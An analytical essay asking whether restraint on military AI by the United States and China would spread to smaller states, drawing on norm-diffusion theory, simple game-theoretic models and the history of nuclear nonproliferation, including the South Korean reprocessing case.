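# Does restraint on military AI by leading powers spread to smaller states?

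## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for tasks ranging from payroll and maintenance to choosing targets. Governments have discussed limits on some of these uses since the 2010s. A recurring argument is that the leading military powers should adopt limits first, because smaller states will follow them. Whether they would depends on how policies spread between states, and past cases give some evidence on that.

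A leading power here is a state with global military reach and a large share of advanced military AI. The United States and China meet this definition, and Russia is included for its diplomatic weight. All other states count as smaller states, from well-armed ones such as Israel, Türkiye, India and Pakistan to states such as Malawi. The claim covers all of them but matters most for the well-armed ones. Restraint means a limit that a state accepts on developing, holding, using or exporting a weapon. Political scientists call it diffusion when one state's adoption of a policy makes another state's adoption more likely.

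### What there is to restrain

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that searches an area and picks out a tank to attack by itself qualifies, but one that a pilot steers into the tank by video link does not.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human, who then decides, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) gives two examples from recent wars: Lavender, software that Israel used for intelligence and targeting in Gaza, and Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, which US forces used in Iran. In practice, the difference between such software and an autonomous weapon can become small, because people who approve a machine's recommendations all day may stop examining them,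 a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

AI could also be used in nuclear command, the warning systems, communications and procedures through which a government decides on a nuclear strike and orders it. It could, for instance, interpret warning data without being able to launch missiles. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy tried to cover such uses by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for those that carry it out.

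A government can accept limits on any of these through national policy, which it can write and change on its own. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the best-known example. A government can also join others in a declaration, which has political weight but no legal force. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and later invited other governments to endorse it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents. A declaration can also involve only two governments. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

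A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Talks on autonomous weapons have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum in Geneva with 128 parties. It decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the November 2026 conference ended without a commitment to binding rules.

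The history of arms control gives only limited support for treating a treaty as the serious form of restraint and the other forms as substitutes. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre reviewed more than a century of attempts at arms control and concluded that legal status makes little difference to whether a limit holds. In their view, limits usually hold because states fear that an adversary will answer a violation in kind.

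### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

The strong form of the claim is that restraint by the leading powers is enough to make other states adopt it too. Few people make this claim without qualification. The closest is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. They called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and urged them to use a "narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines. Their model was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow decided that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them both and together "brought about" the nonproliferation regime, under which 186 countries have pledged not to build a bomb.

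Even this essay does not claim that restraint is enough. It partly credits alliances, in which the promise of American protection persuaded key states not to build their own arsenals, and it acknowledges that Britain and France built bombs despite that protection. A commentary in China-US Focus made a stronger claim, that a bilateral agreement on AI would shape the future "of the entire world", though it expected enforcement to be very difficult.

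Some statements that sound like the strong claim are about duty, and someone could accept them without expecting any other state to follow. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe (Yang, *‘Machine warfare is coming’*). Xiao (2025) wrote in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries have a "special responsibility" to govern military AI.

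Most advocates hold the weak form of the claim, which is only that restraint by leading powers makes restraint by smaller states more likely. Lamberth and Scharre wrote that a joint Chinese and American lead would be "a powerful way to shape other countries' expectations about military AI", but noted that American policy statements alone will not constrain what other states develop. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025), Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin made a similar case for American influence through shared testing methods and diplomacy.

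One well-documented case of a state that saw the leading powers bind themselves and went ahead anyway is enough to disprove the strong form of the claim. The weak form is both more plausible and much harder to test, because it can be true however many states refuse to follow, as long as more would have refused without the leading powers' restraint.

Doubters of both forms of the claim argue that other states will take advantage of restraint. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that if the United States limits its AI companies, other nations can use the pause to catch up or pull ahead. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, made a related objection to the 2023 declaration, arguing that it would restrict American commanders in ways that international law does not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign a deal and then cheat, but that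 is an objection to a deal between leading powers and has little bearing on what Türkiye or Pakistan would do. None of these arguments rests on a study of smaller states' behaviour, but they do identify a motive that the optimistic version leaves out, which is to gain an advantage while others hold back.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told TNW (2021) that militarily dominant countries would lose the most from these weapons because the weapons are so cheap. His argument suggests another such motive, since it gives a leading power a good reason to want a ban. But cheap weapons also give a smaller state with a stronger enemy next door a reason to refuse one.

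Other writers make the reverse claim, that a leading power's refusal discourages others. After the United States and China declined to sign the 2026 REAIM document, The Conversation's article said there was "little doubt" that their absence fed other countries' hesitation. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, also thought it hard for states to endorse principles that great powers might oppose, but they urged middle powers to press on without the great powers. Even if refusal spreads, restraint does not necessarily spread too. A government may decline to sign a text to avoid annoying its protector. If the protector signs, that obstacle disappears, but the government still needs its own reason to limit its forces.

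### Signing, policy and practice

Smaller states can follow a leading power's restraint at three levels: they can sign a text, adopt a national policy, or change what their forces build and use. Depp (2023) observed in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* that the American principles would become a norm, a shared standard of what states ought to do, only if other countries made similar declarations and adopted similar practices. National policy is a step between declaration and practice, because armed forces act on national rules and orders more than on communiqués.

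Türkiye's endorsement of the 2023 declaration on military AI does not by itself show whether Turkish practice changed. By Breaking Defense's count, Türkiye was among the 45 states that had joined the United States in endorsing it. The declaration calls for things like auditable methods and adequate testing but bans no weapon, so Türkiye could endorse it without withdrawing any drones. A Turkish company was by then already making the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and uses AI to find and track targets. Common Dreams (2021) noted that the Kargu-2 might have attacked people autonomously in Libya's civil war, but that episode came before the endorsement and so cannot show whether Turkish practice changed afterwards.

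The same distinction applies to the leading powers. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. Lonergan had already said that the dialogue and incident channel the two governments announced in September have no means of enforcement or verification and are not arms control. If the leading powers have gone no further than a statement, other states could copy only that statement.

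### What a test requires

A smaller state's restraint counts as evidence of spread only if a leading power showed restraint first. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, a figure that *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports alongside American and Russian opposition. Since the United States and Russia oppose the instrument, the 130 governments that support it were not copying either of them.

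Even if a smaller state adopts restraint after a leading power does, it may have other reasons, such as pressure or the milder influence of an alliance. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin want the United States to harmonise its policies on AI in weapons with those of its allies, whose systems must work with American ones. An ally that adopts American rules for that reason would presumably have adopted looser rules just as readily, because it is following its protector rather than choosing restraint.

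Active persuasion also complicates the evidence. Washington had a directive on autonomy in weapons and a set of ethical principles well before the 2023 declaration, but Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms*, judged that it missed an opportunity by not pressing other countries to adopt comparable policies. By May 2026, 54 other states supported the American framework, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. This time the endorsements followed the American policies, as the claim requires, but they also came after American diplomats had sought them, so it is hard to say how many states the example alone would have brought in.

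Smaller states can adopt the same restraint as leading powers out of shared interest, without copying them. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command. If every government already fears a malfunction there, each can reach the same policy on its own. A state may also support banning a weapon because it cannot build one. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that most states in Geneva favoured binding rules, while those that have the technology were reluctant.

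States often sign commitments that require them to give up nothing. This problem affects several of these cases and is the one most likely to mislead a reader of treaty lists. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, about 60 governments endorsed a REAIM document in 2024 that included a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so at least 51 or so of these governments made a pledge about weapons they do not have. The pledge may still have some value as a statement of what is acceptable, but it is almost no evidence of whether those governments would give up a weapon they wanted.

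Restraint is far more informative when a state gives up something useful. The best evidence would come from states that could build the weapon, had a military use for it, and held back after a leading power did, preferably while facing a regional rival (a nearby adversary against which they plan their defence). A cancelled programme or a refused export order would be stronger evidence than a dozen signatures. The leading power's restraint needs the same check. Lamberth and Scharre found that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, so a superpower may have given up little by holding back, and a smaller state that copied it may have given up equally little.

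No single kind of evidence meets all these requirements. The histories of nuclear, chemical and landmine controls cover decades, long enough to see who moved first and whether forces changed, and the records sometimes include the reasons governments gave one another in private. But there are only a few such regimes, and the weapons differ from AI and from each other. These histories also may not show what effect restraint by leading powers has. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) credited the landmine and cluster munition treaties with creating a powerful stigma although the United States and Russia stayed out. If that is right, leading powers are not always necessary, but their participation might still have helped.

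Statistical studies compare many states over many years and can adjust for alliances, wealth and threats. They are the natural way to test the weak claim, which is about odds. But they can adjust only for what someone has measured, and signatures are much easier to count than changes in practice. In a survey experiment, researchers tell respondents, at random, either that another country has shown restraint or that it has not, and compare their answers. Random assignment avoids the problem of rival explanations, but the experiment measures opinion, usually that of people who do not decide what an army buys.

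Declarations and votes on military AI are public and dated, so they are good evidence of what states have formally supported. Evidence of what they do in practice is scarcer. Two drones with the same airframe can run different software, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that a government could pass an inspection and update the code after the inspectors left.

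## Theories of why states copy restraint or refuse it

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006) sets a null hypothesis for theories of diffusion, which is that each government responds only to its own conditions. Political scientists who think states do influence one another disagree about whether they do so through beliefs, evidence, threats or payments. A leading power's example alone could influence other states through beliefs or evidence, but not through threats or payments.

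### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how a norm spreads, in three stages. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to win over governments one at a time. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, helped to found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, and its early members had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough governments agree, a norm cascade follows, in which other states adopt the norm rapidly, even without domestic pressure. The last stage is internalisation, when officials take the norm for granted, and few people now debate whether army medics should have protection.

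Motives change as a norm spreads. Norm entrepreneurs mostly act from conviction or empathy. Governments that join during the cascade want to look legitimate to their own citizens, to belong, and to be well regarded. States that have already adopted the norm press them to join through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions.

Finnemore and Sikkink placed the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its rapid spread, or cascade, at about a third of all states. By 1930, more than eighty years after the first American women's rights convention, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of the states at the time. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on landmines reached about 60 states in May 1997, also roughly a third, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink called the figure tentative and acknowledged that nobody had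 explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Two successful campaigns are weak evidence for a threshold, and a better test would be a campaign that passed a third of states and then stalled.

By Stop Killer Robots' count, about two-thirds of the UN's members support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but there are still no binding rules. This may be because asking for a treaty is not the same as adopting a norm, or because it matters more which states have joined than how many.

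Finnemore and Sikkink allowed for the second possibility by describing some states as critical, meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose unless they accept it. States that neither made nor used landmines were not critical to banning them, but France and Britain were, because they made them. Their support in mid-1997 may have helped to start the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did even though the United States refused to sign.

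Smaller states can adopt a norm before leading powers do. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote more than a decade before Britain and the United States. States other than the leading powers can also be critical to whether a norm works. A limit on cheap attack drones, for example, could fail in its purpose if Türkiye, which makes them, did not join.

If this account is right, restraint by a leading power has the most effect when that power is critical to the weapon and many other states have already accepted the limit. Early in a campaign, it should change little in countries with no domestic movement behind the norm. The account would be hard to defend if a third of all states and every critical one accepted a limit and the rest still did not follow. Researchers would have to name the critical states beforehand for this to be a fair test, because afterwards they could easily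 decide that whichever state stayed out must have been critical.

A state's desire for esteem can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for status than for use in war. A government that wants to resemble a leading power could copy its weapons but not its restraint.

They also suggested that one can detect a norm before conduct changes by checking whether governments feel obliged to explain themselves. The United States kept landmines in South Korea but gave reasons, and they took this as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm. One could check the same thing for a state that stays outside a limit on military AI.

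### Four routes between governments

Simmons and colleagues wanted to explain why markets and democracy spread so widely in the late twentieth century. A few states adopted them early, many followed quickly, and then adoption levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve. A norm cascade would produce that curve, but so would several other processes, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which one was at work. They distinguished four possible processes.

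Coercion is the most direct mechanism. A powerful state changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose, through force, money or control of information. Milder forms of coercion resemble leadership. When several policies would work and each government mainly wants to match the others, a powerful state's choice can become a focal point, the obvious option for everyone to settle on. A large state can also act alone and leave others little choice, as when the US-Canada free trade agreement pushed Mexico towards liberalisation.

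Policies can spread through competition, as governments match the states that compete with them for investment and export customers. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had. Policies should therefore spread among weaker states and among stronger ones, but not necessarily from stronger to weaker. By the same logic, Pakistan would watch India's weapons policy more closely than that of the United States. Competition can also reverse the effect of a leading power's restraint, because when that power stops exporting a weapon, other states can sell to its customers.

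Learning means treating another country's experience as evidence. In the strict version, called Bayesian updating, a government revises its degree of belief according to how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true or false. A leading power's restraint may be weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a smaller state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that giving up a weapon is militarily harmless, and then sees a leading power give the weapon up and come to no harm. It would expect that outcome 95 per cent of the time if the weapon is dispensable, but also 80 per cent of the time if it is not, because a leading power has so many other weapons. Its belief rises only to about 34 per cent. If the weapon had instead been given up by a state with few alternatives, which would have escaped harm only 30 per cent of the time had the weapon mattered, the belief would rise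 to about 58 per cent. Real governments also weigh evidence less impartially than this. Lee and Strang found that rich countries gave weight to evidence that cutting public employment worked and discounted evidence that it did not.

Emulation means copying what respected states or peers consider proper, without knowing whether it will work at home. States that emulate others often sign an agreement without carrying it out. Strang and Chang found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

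Each route leads to a different expectation about smaller states:

| Route | If a leading power restrains itself | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | States that depend on its arms, money or protection follow when it presses them | Dependent states follow no more often than independent ones |
| Competition | A state follows if its own rivals do | States restrain themselves while their rivals keep building |
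| Learning | States wait, then follow if restraint has cost little | States follow before the results are in, or after bad ones |
| Emulation | Admirers and cultural peers sign early, whether or not they can comply | Shared ties make no difference once threats and dependence are taken into account |

Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the routes overlap. The studies they introduced found that competition was the main driver of investment treaties and tax reform, while a mixture of learning and emulation drove cuts in public employment. All of these were economic or political reforms. There is reason to expect armies to be slower to copy others on faith, because a state can repeal a bad tax but may discover in a war that it gave up the wrong weapon.

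### Socialisation by a dominant power

Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, asked how a hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate international politics, gets the leaders of weaker states to accept its idea of order as their own. They called this process socialisation. A hegemon may persuade foreign leaders, who change their beliefs and then their policies. It may pay or threaten them, so that they change their policies first and their beliefs later. Or it may rebuild a country's institutions after occupying it, as the United States did in Germany and Japan, or colonising it.

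Ikenberry and Kupchan gave several reasons why leaders might come to believe in a policy they adopted under pressure. A leader who has given in to a foreign power looks weak at home, and can save face by claiming to agree in principle. People who act against their beliefs feel uncomfortable and tend to adjust those beliefs. Officials who spend years in institutions that the hegemon set up may also absorb the assumptions behind them.

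Ikenberry and Kupchan doubted that persuasion was enough without pressure or material rewards. In their main example, President Woodrow Wilson asked the European Allies in 1918 and 1919 to accept general disarmament, a league of nations and an end to secret diplomacy. Crowds in Britain and France welcomed him. The British and French governments accepted the league and a reduction in armaments but resisted general disarmament. Victory had kept conservative coalitions secure in both countries, so their leaders did not need new ideas, and American isolationism left Wilson with no economic or military help to offer. The United States did better after 1945, when it had much closer economic and military ties with western Europe and politics there was unsettled.

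On this account, restraint that a leading power adopts in a quiet period, without rewards or pressure, should change few foreign leaders' minds. With rewards or pressure, smaller states should comply first and perhaps come to believe in the limit later. A natural test is whether they keep the limit after the pressure stops, since only governments that have accepted the norm will do so. Ikenberry and Kupchan pointed out that belief and mere compliance are hard to tell apart while the hegemon is strong. The clearest evidence against their theory would be leaders who accepted a burdensome limit in settled times because someone had convinced them.

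They described their cases as plausibility probes, meant more to develop hypotheses than to settle them. Their theory is also about a single hegemon, whereas military AI has two leading powers, so a government that dislikes Washington's terms can turn to Beijing unless both ask for the same thing. A leading power that keeps building what it asks others to renounce would also invite doubts about its sincerity. European leaders had grounds to doubt the United States in this way when, after decades of urging Europeans to give up their empires, it began to intervene more in the Third World in the 1960s and 1970s.

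### Adaptation and resistance

Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) count the life cycle among the initial models of the 1990s, which later studies have moved beyond. Some later studies start with the governments that receive a norm. In *How Ideas Spread*, a 2004 study of south-east Asia, Acharya argued that local officials and experts usually rework a foreign norm to fit what they already believe. Acharya called this localisation and took the idea from the region's early history, when rulers sought out Indian ideas of kingship that raised their authority and left out the parts that threatened local institutions.

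The modern evidence comes from two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was for cooperative security, a version of a European idea from the Cold War. ASEAN adopted it, formalised security talks among its members and took the central role in a new security forum for the wider region. The other proposal would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, and it produced only a few weak measures. Acharya argues that ASEAN could adapt cooperative security to extend what it was already doing, whereas the other proposal conflicted with a rule central to its identity.

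Localisation is most likely where existing practices are respected but no longer fully adequate, where the foreign norm overlaps with a local one, and where credible local people who are not seen as serving foreign interests argue for it. For example, if the leading powers adopted a rule requiring human control over every attack, a smaller state with a confident officer corps might accept the rule but define control as a commander's decision to launch the weapon, without anyone approving each target. That definition could let its forces operate much as before.

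Acharya's account would be wrong about such a state if the state adopted the foreign rule unchanged, or if it rejected outright a rule that met all the conditions. Localisation covers nearly everything between full acceptance and refusal, so Acharya's claim that it settles most contests over norms is easily true. Adapting an organisation's procedures, as ASEAN did, is also easier than giving up a weapon that a neighbour has.

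Some governments oppose a new norm in any form. Alan Bloomfield's *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2016) is about actors who defend existing rules against reformers. These defenders have built-in advantages, because they only have to block the decision that reformers need. Those advantages are about as large as they can be in a forum that works by consensus, such as the CCW.

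If a leading power accepts a limit it used to oppose, the remaining defenders lose their strongest member but can still block an agreement. However, a smaller state that objects alone attracts attention it escaped while Russia or the United States was also objecting, so some governments' real positions may become visible only after the leading powers change theirs. Bloomfield's argument would look weak if new limits regularly passed in forums where determined opponents had a veto, and those opponents had neither changed their minds nor received anything in return.

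States can also refuse restraint on principle. Sherman (2022) argued in *Fighting in the Future Tense* that the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing objections abroad because the norms of global governance are incompatible with those of the world's security establishments. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that professional training instils values. An officer whose training stresses keeping ahead of the enemy may regard restraint as a failure of duty, and better information about the weapon would not necessarily change that officer's mind.

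### Two rivals

Defence ministries also have to consider hostile neighbours. In a simple game, two regional rivals each decide whether to build a weapon without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and measure how well a state does overall.

| A state's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Build, if building alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Build, if building alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

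Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build a military AI system. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 points for building and 3 for holding back. If its rival builds, it gets 1 point for building and none for holding back. Building is better by 1 point in either case, so both states build and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring a state that its rival will hold back does not help, because building is still the better choice.

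An outside reward, such as aid, relief from sanctions or a security guarantee (a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one), could encourage restraint. If the reward is worth *r*, a state that holds back gets 3 + *r* instead of the 4 it would get by building when its rival holds back, and *r* instead of 1 when its rival builds. In either case, restraint is the better choice only if *r* is greater than 1.

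Now suppose that building alone is worth 2, perhaps because the weapon is unreliable or the rival would soon catch up. If the rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If the rival builds, the state still does better to build, getting 1 instead of 0. This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, which here are mutual restraint and mutual building. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If a state puts the probability of its rival's restraint at *p*, its own restraint is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one half.

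In a stag hunt, a leading power's example may be enough to persuade two rivals to show restraint. Each can see the example and knows that the other has seen it, so it can serve as a focal point that raises each side's confidence in the other's restraint above the required 50 per cent. A modest reward for restraint, *r*, makes this easier by reducing the required confidence to (1 − *r*)/2. A reward of 0.4 reduces it to 30 per cent, whereas the same reward would not change either side's choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

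A leading power's example is enough only when a state would rather that neither it nor its rival had the weapon than be the only one to have it. Otherwise, the state's incentives have to change. A leading power can change them by rewarding restraint, by punishing states that build the weapon, or, if it is itself the rival, by holding back. Chinese restraint, unlike American restraint, would reduce the threat that India plans against.

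Rivals usually face each other for years, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose building alone is worth 4, each state values every year half as much as the one before, and each promises to hold back until the other builds and then to build for ever. Lasting mutual restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. A cheat gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, which is worth 5 after discounting, so cheating is worse than restraint against a rival who keeps the promise. If the rival intends to build from the start, building straight away is still better, because it is worth 2 and holding back first is worth 1.

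Lamberth and Scharre find that fear of a reply in kind usually upholds arms control. But this depends on each side noticing when the other cheats. A state that can hide new targeting software in an old drone may benefit from cheating year after year without provoking a reply, and then both sides again have an incentive to cheat.

### A cascade that stops

Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978, offer one explanation of tipping that Finnemore and Sikkink lacked. Imagine ten states, each of which accepts a limit once a certain number of others, its threshold, have done so. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with a threshold of 0 joins at once, but no other state follows because each needs at least two others to have joined first.

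Now suppose the first state is a leading power and the others count it as two members. The two states waiting for two members join, which raises the count to four. The states waiting for three and four then join, which raises it to six. The rest join in the same way, ending with the state that was waiting for nine.

Membership has grown from one state to ten, although only the first state has become more important and none has become keener on restraint. This is a strong theoretical argument for the weak form of the claim that smaller states follow. It also shows that a membership list can mislead, because an observer who saw only one signature would probably conclude that the other nine states were opposed.

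Campaigners could also close the gap without a leading power, by finding a state that is waiting for two members but would agree to join after one. The other states would then join in turn, even if every state counted equally. If a leading power did join and no other state followed, either the gap was elsewhere in the sequence or states were not deciding by how many others had joined.

Regional rivals base their decisions on each other rather than on how many states have joined. If two rivals are added to the ten states, and each will join only after the other has, the ten still join but the rivals do not. A hundred more signatories would not change this, nor would counting the leading power as two states or twenty. The rivals become holdouts, the term for states that stay outside a widely accepted restraint, and they may be the pair most likely to use the weapon on each other.

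They could still join on the same day, under an agreement between themselves or with a mediator's help. If their relationship is a stag hunt, both would be content to stay in, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each would want to leave as soon as the other was bound.

### Collusion by the powerful

The main rival to explanations based on norms is that smaller states hold back because powerful ones make them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out this view in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons and worked together to prevent it by pressuring weaker states and offering them inducements.

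The rival game shows why the two superpowers would have needed each other's cooperation. Suppose each rival has a superpower as its patron, and building alone yields 4. One patron offers its client 1.2 for restraint, and the other offers nothing. The first client does slightly better by holding back, since it gets 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get if it also built, but it now faces an armed enemy that receives 4. No patron would want to put its own client in that position. If both patrons offer 1.2, both clients hold back and neither superpower has weakened its own side. Companies in a cartel face a similar problem, since each will restrict its output only if the others do.

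In this account, smaller states do not copy anyone's restraint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to renounce them, so most members accepted a limit that the leading powers did not. Even Kissinger and Allison, who say Washington and Moscow jointly brought about the nonproliferation regime, describe something closer to collusion than to leadership by example.

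If Coe and Vaynman are right, few states will follow a leading power that restrains itself without pressing others to do the same, but many will give up a weapon when two leading powers jointly press them to, even if those powers keep it. The states most likely to refuse are those that neither power can hurt and those whose patron needs them too much to insist. The arrangement should also weaken when the leading powers stop cooperating. Their collusion theory would look weaker if states beyond the reach of pressure gave up a weapon as often as dependent ones did, or if the limits survived a long breakdown in cooperation between the leading powers.

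That last piece of evidence is not decisive, because Ikenberry and Kupchan would also expect some limits to survive. If leaders come to believe in policies they first adopted under pressure, a regime that began as collusion could become a norm, and its later years would look the same on either account. The early years are more informative because few governments had had time to change their beliefs. The relevant evidence from that period is which states joined before anyone had pressed them and what the others received in return for joining.

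## Nuclear weapons: how restraint spread, and where it did not

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, four countries had them in 1963 and nine have them now, although dozens could build them. Most states that could have built a bomb have therefore held back.

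The leading powers' example can explain little of this. For most of this history those powers were the United States and the Soviet Union, which both kept adding to their arsenals while asking other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. China, a leading power in military AI today, was poor and not yet a leading power when it tested its first bomb in 1964.

### What the treaty asks, and of whom

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 places different obligations on nuclear-weapon states and other members. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone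 or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to open their nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They keep the right to nuclear power, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

These duties are very uneven. A state without nuclear weapons renounces them when it joins the treaty, but the disarmament clause contains no deadline, numbers or inspections. The first American and Soviet drafts had no such clause, and states without nuclear weapons insisted on adding it (Scheinman, 2021, *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*). *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) notes that the clause obliges members only to pursue disarmament measures, not to conclude them.

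Cameron cites research by Matthew Harries, who argued that so many governments accepted this because enough of them valued the security of a treaty that also bound other states without the bomb. They would not give up that security for the sake of disarmament. The clause helped them present the deal as a policy of peace rather than as accepting second-class status. If Harries is right, smaller states were mainly trading restraint with one another. Access to nuclear technology was a weaker inducement to join than it seems, because members could still work with non-members, and Washington was wary of cutting off important non-members such as Brazil.

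The superpowers' motives fit the collusion theory well. After China's test, an American government committee warned that India and Egypt might be next and that European states would then be hard to hold back. Cameron describes how Washington and Moscow settled their differences in 1966. The United States dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding a ban on training allied forces to deliver American bombs. However, CSIS points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Cold War, which collusion does not explain as easily.

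Sceptics say the treaty mostly attracted states that never wanted a bomb. That is surely true of many of its more than 190 members, so the most informative cases are states that had begun work on a bomb or had a strong reason to.

### Allies that gave way

Historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted its own bomb, but its leaders refused to rule one out, and the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed Germany enough that it might have gone to war over one. By Cameron's account, the United States agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and West Germany would have risked losing that force if it had moved towards a bomb. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that promises of protection may not have been enough and that Washington also needed to threaten to abandon its ally. Miller (2016) explains the reasoning: an ally in danger can never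 fully trust its protector's future promises, so it will want its own bomb unless seeking one would mean losing the protection it already has.

West Germany could do without nuclear weapons of its own partly because the United States, which protected it, had so many. American restraint would have made this arrangement harder to sustain. Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that superior forces had prevailed in the Cuban missile crisis and that the West needed to strengthen its nuclear and conventional forces.

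South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began with doubts about American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites research that identifies this decision as a major reason for President Park Chung-hee's secret programme. Park's government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In late 1974, American officials worked out what the government was planning.

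Canada moved first, by making NPT membership a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor, and Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975. It still wanted the French plant. France told Washington that it would not object to Seoul cancelling the purchase if the French company recovered its costs. In September the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, demanded that Seoul cancel it, and the acting foreign minister refused, saying that Japan was doing the same. In October an American official told South Korea's ambassador that a year's uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, and the ambassador called the point "devastating".

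American officials used pressure as well as argument. Of two memos published by the National Security Archive, one warned that the plant could erode support in the United States for the security relationship with South Korea. The other judged that Seoul was partly bluffing and recommended keeping up the pressure. By December the South Koreans were asking what nuclear assistance they would receive if they cancelled, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). They gave up the plant early in 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt the plans a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

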